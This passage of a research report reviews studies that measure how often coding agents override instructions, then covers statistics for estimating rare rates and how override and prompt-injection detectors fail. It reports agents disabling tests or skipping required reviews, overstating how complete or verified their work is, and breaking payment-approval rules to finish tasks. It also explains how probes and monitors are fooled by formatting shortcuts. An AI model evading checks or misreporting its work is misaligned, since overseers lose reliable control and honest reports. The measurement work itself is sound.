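Problems also cluster by project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. An average over 1,639 repositories may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in any particular operator's traffic.

### Skipped checks and false reports

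The research organisation Transluce studied related behavior in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and its own staff. A language model judged whether the agent had weakened a check on its own work without permission ("monitor evasion"), for example by disabling a test or skipping a required review. It also judged whether the agent had described its work as more complete or better verified than the evidence supported ("overselling"). A case counted as severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or the conduct was flagrant. A second model then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

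| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The same judge with the same rubrics found monitor evasion about twenty times as often in one pool as in the other. The pools differ in users, tasks and models, and the study can't separate these influences. One influence is the number of rules an agent could break. Many sessions contain no check that an agent could evade. A single user, whose projects had detailed rules for code review, accounted for 41, or almost half, of the severe cases of monitor evasion in *SWE-chat*. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. More explicit rules create more opportunities for conflict, the first factor of the decomposition, so an operator with strict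 rules may see more violations even with the same model.

These behaviors only partly overlap with instruction overrides. In one session, the user had explicitly started a prescribed workflow. The agent reasoned that it should respect that choice, then judged the fix too small to need the workflow and built it directly, which fits the definition of an override well. But disabling an automatic check can count as monitor evasion even if nobody gave an instruction about it, and overselling often breaks no instruction. An agent that adds comments after the user has asked for none overrides an instruction but appears in neither category. The rates near 2% therefore do not estimate how many sessions contain an override. They are also not independent of the results from Tang and colleagues, since both studies use *SWE-chat* and probably share many sessions.

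### Standing instructions in context files

Many software projects keep standing instructions for agents in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents' commits (saved sets of code changes) followed these instructions. The check looks at the files themselves, so it doesn't rely on complaints.

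A language model extracted the instructions and identified 6,552 that were explicit, actionable and possible to check in a commit. Another model wrote ten candidate scripts per instruction to test for compliance, along with artificial commits to try them on. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it passed at least two of these trials and broadly agreed with another script. They had accepted scripts for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 of those had a relevant commit to check, which gave 18,594 pairs of instruction and commit.

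Mean compliance was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in only some of the relevant commits. This split partly reflects small samples, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 540 had exactly one, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still at 0% or 100%.

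The study's 40.2% average non-compliance gives each instruction equal weight, however often it applied. Suppose a file contains one instruction that the agent follows in all 99 relevant commits and another that it breaks in the only commit where it applies. Mean compliance is 50%, although the agent broke an instruction in only 1% of the checks. The 40.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that agents break an instruction in 40% of commits, and we can't use it as π in the precision formula.

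Errors in the scripts bias the figure in both directions. In a manual review of 94 accepted scripts, 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file as a literal requirement, which makes a script too strict. Such scripts could account for some of the instructions that agents seemingly never followed. The scripts also inspect whole files instead of the changed lines, so they could count violations in older code against an agent. But 62.3% of the scripts report compliance by default when a commit contains nothing relevant. Voria and colleagues filter out irrelevant commits, but any they miss raise the compliance rate. The figure also omits violations that someone fixed before the commit.

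The study covers only instructions whose effects remain visible in files. It excludes even a clear instruction to run the linter (a program that checks code for common faults), because a commit doesn't show whether the agent did so. A failed check also doesn't show why the agent didn't follow an instruction. The agent may have followed a habit, lost track of the file or received a different request from the user.

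### Rates from constructed tests

Constructed tests make violations common enough to study, and some also show how much a model's habits contribute. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over places such as the system prompt, project files and user messages. To find out which rules opposed a habit, the researchers ran tasks without the rule and observed what the models did, a comparison that logs cannot provide. Where such evidence was missing, they relied on their own judgement.

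Models failed between 14% and 28% of all rule checks, and between 21% and 34% of checks for rules that opposed a default. Every model was less accurate on rules that opposed a default than it was overall, by an average of 5.8 points. This gap understates the difference between the two kinds of rules, because rules that opposed a default made up about half of the overall checks. Separating the two groups gives rough average failure rates of 28% for rules that opposed a default and 16% for the rest, a difference of about 12 points. If the two kinds of rules are otherwise equally difficult, more than half of the failures on rules that opposed a default would have happened even without an opposing default. Counting all of these failures as overrides would therefore overstate the second factor considerably.

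The 60 tasks are also harder than a random selection would be. *Harness-IF* chose them from 80 candidates partly for their difficulty and for how well they separated models. That makes sense for a benchmark, but the failure rates therefore depend on the selection.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they cannot finish without breaking a rule. For example, a user asks for a batch of payments to go out, but one payment lacks a required approval and the approver is away. Across twelve open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. When the test setup also told agents to keep going until the task was finished and sent them back to work when they stopped, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

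Almost none of the violations of document rules in the persistent runs happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of them, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. But most of these cases set a written request against a written rule, and in a sample of violations the judge examined, agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often habit alone overrides an instruction. They do show that the violation rate for the same rule can change ninefold, from 4.7% to 43.6%, depending on where the rule appears and how hard the setup pushes for completion. Rates varied even more between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b in persistent runs with the rule in a document.

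Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested something closer to a conflict between an instruction and a learned default. They told agents to go against common security and privacy practice, such as by writing passwords directly into test code or leaving user records unanonymised. Each run had twelve coding requests, and the researchers used a simple text search to check whether the agent had complied. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against the instruction.

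Without such comments, GPT-5 mini always obeyed the instruction to leave records unanonymised. With them, it violated the instruction almost every time. When the instruction was to skip a repeated security check for the sake of speed, GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100% by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never violated it. The models mostly followed the opposite instructions, which favored security or privacy. This asymmetry suggests that learned preferences cause many of the violations, but the comments matter too. An agent that reads a notice from the legal department against sharing raw records may take it as new information about what the organisation wants. Even without hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to insert the required passwords. A judge found no sign that these failures were intentional, so some may reflect inability.

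These rates don't show how often models override instructions in ordinary use, because each test is designed to include a conflict. At the 28% failure rate from *Harness-IF*, failures would occur in 0.28% of turns if 1% of turns contained an instruction that opposed a default, and in 2.8% if 10% did. None of the studies described here measured how often such instructions occur. The failure rate may also be different in ordinary use. Test designers can raise it by choosing difficult rules, adding pressure or removing acceptable alternatives. A short test can make it too low, since violations in Saebo and colleagues' runs tended to rise as the session went on.

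The table compares the estimates. Its bias column gives the likely error in treating each rate as the prevalence of overrides in ordinary use.

| Source | Unit | Definition | Rate | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, rough calculation | User turn | Visible episode that the judge attributed to a default | 0.35% in editors, 0.11% at the command line | Too low, because of silent corrections and unknown causes; label errors could push either way |
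| Tang and colleagues, rough calculation | User turn | Visible violation of an explicit constraint, any cause | 4.3% in editors, 2.5% at the command line | Too high, because it includes other causes; silent corrections partly offset this |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Session | Severe monitor evasion or severe overselling | 1.8–1.9% in one pool, 0–0.1% in the other | Unclear, because the behaviors only partly overlap with overrides |
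| Voria and colleagues | Instruction, averaged over its relevant commits | Commit fails a script that checks the instruction | 40.2% on average, median 0% | Too high as a rate per turn; script errors push both ways |
| *Harness-IF* | Rule check in a test run | Failure on a rule that opposes a default | 21–34% across models | Too high, because the test supplies the conflicts and includes failures with other causes |
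| Lee and colleagues | Test run | Agent breaks a rule that blocks its task | 4.7–43.6%, depending on the setup | Too high, because every run with a rule forces a conflict |
| Saebo and colleagues | Coding request in a test run | Code violates a standing instruction | 0–100%, depending on model and setup | Too high where the setup adds pressure; every request contains a conflict |

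## How can a rare override rate be estimated without reading every transcript?

An operator can estimate its override rate by having people read and label a random sample of turns. When overrides are rare, most of the sampled turns contain none, and a sample of practical size may show only that the rate is below some limit. Detectors and language-model judges can reduce the reading, but a judge helps little unless its false-positive rate is very low, and people still have to read many turns that no detector flagged.

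### Reading a random sample

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random turns from the invented deployment, where 0.1% of turns are overrides. They will find one override on average, and none 37% of the time. If they find exactly one, the estimate is 0.1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or about 3 to 560 overrides a day.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain one override or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain one or more. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for such small counts, and here it gives a lower limit below zero.

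If reviewers find no overrides in a sample of n turns, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% limit on the override rate. At an override rate of π, the probability that the sample contains no override is (1 − π)^n, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. Finding no overrides in 1,000 turns rules out only rates above 0.3%, or 300 overrides a day.

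The same problem occurs in cancer research, where scientists look for RNA variants that are absent from normal tissue. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* points out that a rare variant will usually be missing from a small set of normal samples even if it occurs in normal tissue. When the analysis accounted for this, the data supported absence from normal tissue for 8 candidates instead of 981.

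The table shows how many random turns reviewers need to read for three different aims.

| Aim | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one override | 300 | 3,000 |
| Estimate within ±50% of the true rate | 1,500 | 15,400 |
| Estimate within ±20% of the true rate | 9,500 | 96,000 |

The estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the number of overrides found. The second row requires about 15 and the third about 96. At two minutes per turn, reading 3,000 turns takes 100 hours and reading 96,000 takes 3,200 hours.

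*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated how often fine-tuned language models produce rare failures, using 1,024 labelled outputs per estimate. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the targets.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge can label far more turns than people can, but the share it flags differs from the override rate because it misses some overrides and flags some ordinary turns. The flagged rate is the denominator of the precision formula, written here with sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate):

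flagged rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 2.5% of turns and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated override rate is (0.025 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.57%. If specificity is really 0.975, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag. If it is 0.985, the estimate is 1.1%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate from 0.57% to 0.64%.

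The operator therefore has to know the judge's specificity more precisely than the override rate they are trying to measure. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-labelled turns without an override, and the interval for the override rate would still run from zero to 1.1%. Human labels would be more useful on their own, because people reading 3,000 random turns would find about 17 overrides, which gives a narrower interval of 0.33% to 0.91%.

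In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the corrected estimate is better than one from human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a large calibration set, their formula implies that the judge's error rate must be below roughly the rate being measured. At a prevalence of 0.1%, sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 0.999. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough at any prevalence. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

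Researchers underestimated this uncertainty in a study of coronavirus antibodies in California. In April 2020, 50 of the 3,330 people they tested (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for demographics, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the population had been infected. But the evidence on specificity came from 401 known negative samples, two of which had tested positive. The exact interval for that false-positive rate reaches 1.8%, so all 50 positives could have been false. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) includes the uncertainty in specificity and gives an interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate.

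Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. They corrected an HIV rate among 225 pregnant people from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. Many published intervals would leave out this uncertainty. All but one of the non-Bayesian intervals compared in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* are calculated as if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly.

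Even without human labels, the flagged rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate of any judge that is better than chance. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this limit to counties where very few people tested positive to show that a test used across Slovakia had high specificity. In the example above, a flagged rate of 2.5% means specificity is at least 0.975. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the override rate could be anything from zero to 2.8%.

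The same limit applies to estimates from real judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. Its specificity, measured on 94 pairs, was 0.968, which implies a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.

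Low sensitivity can make the true rate very uncertain or impossible to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of defect in an agent's conversations. On one dataset it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the rate. If such a judge flagged 10% of turns, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is itself rough because the study measured recall per type of defect instead of per turn.

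Pinterest uses language models to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying the correction once the judge's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At a measured rate of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. Confirming that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human-labelled ordinary turns with no false alarms, by the rule of three.

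### Reading more of the high-scoring turns

Reviewers can find more overrides by concentrating on turns that a detector scores highly. The estimate stays unbiased if every turn has a known, non-zero chance of selection and reviewers weight each turn they read by one divided by that chance (its inverse-probability weight).

A second invented deployment also has 100,000 turns but more overrides than the first. Reviewers divide the turns into two groups, or strata, by detector score, and read 1,000 in total.

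| Stratum | Turns | Read | Overrides found | Weight | Estimated overrides | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 3.3 | 200 | 156–250 |
| All others | 99,000 | 700 | 1 | 141 | 141 | 4–790 |

The estimated total is 341 overrides, or 0.34% of turns. The low-scoring stratum accounts for about 97% of the estimate's variance. If reviewers had found no overrides there instead of one, the estimate would have been 200, and if they had found two, it would have been 483. A single labelling mistake in that stratum could therefore change the estimate by about 141.

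If these estimates are right, the total has a standard error of about 143, compared with 184 for a simple random sample of 1,000 turns. Reading only 100 of the high-scoring turns and 900 of the others would reduce it to about 131, because the override rate among the high-scoring turns is already fairly well known, even though they contain most of the overrides that reviewers find.

A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For this reason, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling as a cheaper way for platforms to report how many violations they miss. The classifier only sorts the comments into strata, and people decide which ones break the rules.

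Pinterest's system gives each item its own selection probability instead of using two strata. The probability rises with the item's views and risk score. A small constant added to the score lets even the least suspicious items enter the sample, and new items without a score get a typical one. Dobi and colleagues also check whether a few heavily weighted violations dominate the result, and send those to experts when the estimate moves unexpectedly. The rare-failure study had the same problem with a related method. Where its sampling covered the failures poorly, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because one failure had a very large weight.

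### Why reading only the alarms is not enough

A team that reads only flagged turns can learn the detector's precision, but not its recall or the override rate. In the second deployment, a team that read only the 1,000 highest-scoring turns would find about 200 overrides. The detector could have missed 4 others or 790, so its recall could be anywhere between about 20% and 98%.

Reading some of the unflagged turns solves the problem only if the calculation uses the weights. In the example, 60 of the 61 overrides that reviewers read had high scores, which suggests a recall of 98%. With the weights, recall is 200/341, or 59%. The false-positive rate also falls from 26% to 0.8%, because reviewers read a much larger share of the high-scoring turns.

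Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that disease is as common among unverified patients as among verified patients with the same screening result. For the two strata above, this correction gives the same answer as the weights. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend it to several screening tests.

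The correction needs at least one verified patient with a negative screening result, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that it works poorly when there are few false negatives. The example has only one false negative. The correction also fails if reviewers choose unflagged turns because a user complained about them, since overrides are probably more common in those turns than in other unflagged ones.

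### Combining human labels with a judge

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge to make a small human-labelled sample more precise. The judge labels all turns, people label a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far the judge's rate is from the human one:

estimate = judge's rate on all turns − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

For example, suppose the judge flags 2.5% of all turns. In a random sample of 3,000 turns, it flags 78 (2.6%), while people reading the same turns find 17 overrides (0.57%). Subtracting the judge's average error in the sample (2.6% − 0.57%) from 2.5% gives an estimate of 0.47%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the error is measured against human labels on a random sample.

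Unbiased doesn't mean precise, however. With the judge from the earlier example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98), the variance of this estimate is about 3.6 times that of the human labels alone. The judge's many false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all turns − judge's rate on the sample)

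Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.55% with a variance about 18% lower than from the human labels alone. The same precision therefore needs about 18% fewer human labels.

The number of human labels a judge saves depends mostly on its false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90, a judge would save 4% of the human labels with a false-positive rate of 2%, 43% with a rate of 0.1%, and 81% with a rate of 0.01%. These figures assume the best value of λ, which the operator has to estimate from the overrides in the human sample. If the reviewers find none, PPI++ sets λ to zero and the estimate is also zero, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound.

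*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the 90% intervals from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the prevalence was close to 50% in the Chatbot Arena data and between 10% and 90% in the paper's simulations, so these results don't show how well the intervals work for rare events.

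The same is true of a newer method that chooses which cases people should check as the labels come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the method needed 616 human labels instead of 742 to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, but that share was 55%. For rare overrides, combining prediction-powered inference with stratified sampling probably makes more sense. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) describes the weights and intervals for this when there are a few large strata.

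### What reviewers need to see

All of these methods treat human labels as correct. To label a turn as an override, a reviewer has to check every part of the definition, which the last response alone rarely allows. Reviewers also need the system prompt, any context files, the earlier conversation, tool outputs and a list of available tools. They shouldn't see the detector's score, because it could influence their decision.

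Tang and colleagues gave their judge whole sessions because a developer's complaint in turn 8 may only make sense alongside an instruction in turn 3. To fit long sessions, they cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping as little as 500 characters per turn. The judge still couldn't determine the cause of almost half of the episodes in which agents wrote faulty code or misreported their work, often because the cause depended on files or program states that weren't in the log. They suggest saving snapshots of the project along with the conversation.

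It helps to label violations and their causes separately. If reviewers find 10 violations of explicit instructions, attribute 4 to a default and can't explain 3, the sample contains between 4 and 7 overrides. Forcing a decision on the 3 unclear cases would hide that uncertainty.

Disagreement between reviewers is easy to overlook when overrides are rare. If two reviewers each mark 0.1% of turns as overrides but never the same ones, they still agree on 99.8% of turns. A more useful figure is the number of turns both reviewers marked divided by the number at least one marked, which in this case is zero.

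People also make false-positive errors, and when overrides are rare, even a few can make up much of the count. A second person can quickly check every turn the first reviewer marked, because there are so few, but this can only lower the count. To estimate how many overrides the first reviewer missed, the second also has to read a random sample of unmarked turns. Before Pinterest starts using a new prevalence measure, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels.

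### Sessions, users and model updates

The intervals above assume turns are independent, but overrides tend to cluster. A model can break the same standing instruction repeatedly, and the failures Tang and colleagues studied clustered by project.

If reviewers read m turns from each session, clustering multiplies the variance by about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between turns in the same session. Suppose they read 60 sessions of 50 turns, or 3,000 turns in total, and ρ is 0.1. The variance is then 5.9 times as large, and the sample is only as informative as about 500 independent turns. If it contains no overrides, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

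Reading one turn from each of 3,000 sessions avoids most of this loss but takes longer, because reviewers have to learn the context of every session. If they choose sessions at random and then one turn from each, they have to weight each turn by the length of its session, or turns from short sessions will count too much.

When a sample contains several turns per session, the interval should account for that. The operator can draw whole sessions at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this thousands of times. The study of AI reviewers resampled its 82 papers this way instead of treating pairs of comments from the same paper as independent. If one user accounts for many of the overrides, the operator should resample users instead of sessions.

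A model update can change the override rate, so an old estimate may no longer apply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, reviewers would need to read about 23,500 random turns from before the update and as many from after it.

An update can also change how often the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it remains valid when the true rate changes, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same traffic as the judge's labels. But the correction only works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can differ greatly between the models being judged. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 1.09 for Gemma 3. A sum of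 1 is no better than chance. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind when one set of error rates was used for both models, and the 95% interval excluded zero.

If only the judge changes, the operator can run the new judge on the transcripts people have already labelled. If the model changes, those transcripts no longer represent its behavior, and people have to label new ones.

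## Do error rates measured on conflict prompts hold in ordinary traffic?

Error rates measured on conflict prompts probably don't hold closely in ordinary traffic, where they could be higher or lower. The precision figures computed so far take recall and the false-positive rate from a test set and change only the share of overrides. No study described here has checked whether an override detector keeps those rates on ordinary turns. In tests of detectors for related problems, such as attacks on agents, false-positive rates differed more than tenfold between some kinds of harmless input.

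### What has to stay the same

Recomputing precision for a new prevalence is valid if scores have the same distribution in real traffic as in the test set, both among turns with an override and among turns without one. Prevalence-weighted AUPRC, which recomputes the whole precision–recall curve for a chosen prevalence, relies on the same assumption.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that a classifier's error rates may change with the class mix if a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates, or if the features the classifier reads are causes of the class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many domains the class causes the features. When an infection spreads, more people have a fever and a cough, but each patient's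 symptoms stay the same, so the error rates of a test based on those symptoms also stay the same. They agreed that even in these domains, error rates may change if some subgroups grow faster than others.

Instruction overrides have both problems. Prompts help cause overrides, so when overrides become more or less common, the prompts have often changed too. Turns without an override also fall into very different groups. In most of them, no instruction opposes a habit of the model. In a few, an instruction does and the model obeys it, and this smaller group makes up most or all of the turns without an override in conflict sets.

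The overall false-positive rate is an average of the subgroups' rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the turns without an override. Suppose the 100 daily overrides in the invented deployment come from 1,000 conflicts. The model then obeys in the other 900, and 99,000 turns contain no conflict. A detector with a recall of 0.97 flagged 3% of the obeyed conflicts in its test set, so it should raise 27 false alarms on the 900. The test result doesn't show how often it flags turns without a conflict. If it flags 0.1% of them, it raises another 99 false alarms, and precision is 43%. If it flags 10%, it raises another 9,900, and precision is 1%.

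### Hard and easy negatives

The false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because a conflict in which the model obeyed resembles an override much more closely than an ordinary request does. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a simpler task, deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. One method, which compares three-letter sequences, wrongly matched 0.0% of random pairs but 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. Deployed matching systems mostly handle the difficult pairs, because an earlier step removes the rest, so a test on random pairs would understate their error rate. Testing an override detector on a conflict set, which contains mostly hard cases, could instead overstate its false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic.

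*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar difference for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of short harmless questions about security, and 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A test set with equal numbers of ordinary short prompts and short security questions would give a false-positive rate of 3.7%. If only 1% of harmless traffic were short security questions and the rest were ordinary short prompts, the rate would be 0.76%.

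However, the low rate on ordinary prompts was partly deliberate. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary traffic as well as security questions, and set the threshold by weighting errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on the difficult harmless ones. Without these steps, a probe trained only on conflicts may not have such a low rate.

The mix of negatives can change precision substantially even when prevalence, recall and the threshold stay fixed. Abbasi and colleagues measured this for detectors of hijacked agents, which follow an attacker's instruction they should have ignored, a related but different failure. Their detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of benign sessions, 38.7% of hard negatives and 21.8% of sessions in which an attack had failed. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was 7.6% for a test pool in which 27% of the negatives were hard.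 Precision would be 11.7% with only benign negatives and 3.9% with only hard ones.

### Ordinary inputs that set off a probe

A turn that looks harmless to a person can still get a high score. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. The usual test takes its negatives from other moments in the same attacked sessions. On six open models, standard probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in this test. But a classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, reached 0.91 to 0.98. Like the metadata baseline for the conflict probes, it used no hidden states.

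Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injected text. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of look-alikes, in which a harmless notice replaced the attacker's request but kept its formatting. The probes had learned to recognise the moments and the formatting that went with attacks in the training data. Adding matched negatives, mainly clean twins and look-alikes, to the training data with the classifier held fixed reduced false alarms from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes.

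Override detectors could have learned similar shortcuts. ELCD, for example, may respond to the mere presence of a user message. Its normal test cases had no user message, but almost every turn in real traffic has one.

In the same study, Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. In applications left out of the standard probes' training, this threshold flagged 2% to 11%, depending on the model. The same increase in the invented deployment would turn an expected 1,000 false alarms a day into 2,000 to 11,000. All the applications were simulated, so real traffic could differ more.

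Prompt length alone can have an even larger effect. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of ordinary long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Its score depends on the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt, so longer prompts are more likely to score high. A probe that averages over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because the harmless text lowered the average. Conflict prompts are usually short, so error rates measured on them may not hold for coding sessions, which can be very long.

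### Tools missing from the training data

Abbasi and colleagues tested another kind of unfamiliar input by hiding the names of tools that their detectors had seen in training. The sessions came from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark with 103 tools. One detector used only general features of the agent's behavior, such as the number of steps. Another added counts of the agent's calls to each tool, and a third was a small neural network that read the calls in order.

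| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely, so an operator who chose the sequence detector for its results on familiar tools would have the worst one for new tools. The behavior-only detector matched the tool-count detector when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools, so a moderate change in an agent's tools could remove the tool-count detector's advantage.

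This happened mostly because the sequence detector's training data contained no unknown tools. The detector has a special input marker for such tools, but its response to that marker was essentially arbitrary because it had never been trained on it. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random 20% of tool names with the marker during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many tools they hid.

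That fix doesn't solve the whole problem, because thresholds also failed for a detector without that gap. This detector represented each step by the meaning of its text, so it treated a new tool name like any other text. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains. When the researchers held out a whole domain from training, the rate rose to 4.6–10.6% in three of the five domains. In the other two, recall fell from about 80% to 62% and 35%.

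### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that six included no test on a second benchmark. When they ran such a test, every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance level on recorded agent sessions from AgentDojo (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's difficulty alone does not explain the chance-level results.

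The detectors had probably learned how each benchmark was made. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions in AgentDrift but in only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no benign session. A detector can get a nearly perfect score from such clues without learning anything about hijacked agents.

Even AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, depends on the choice of negatives. Adding unsuccessful attacks to the AgentDojo negatives raised the tool-count detector's AUROC from 0.47 to 0.63, with no change to the detector.

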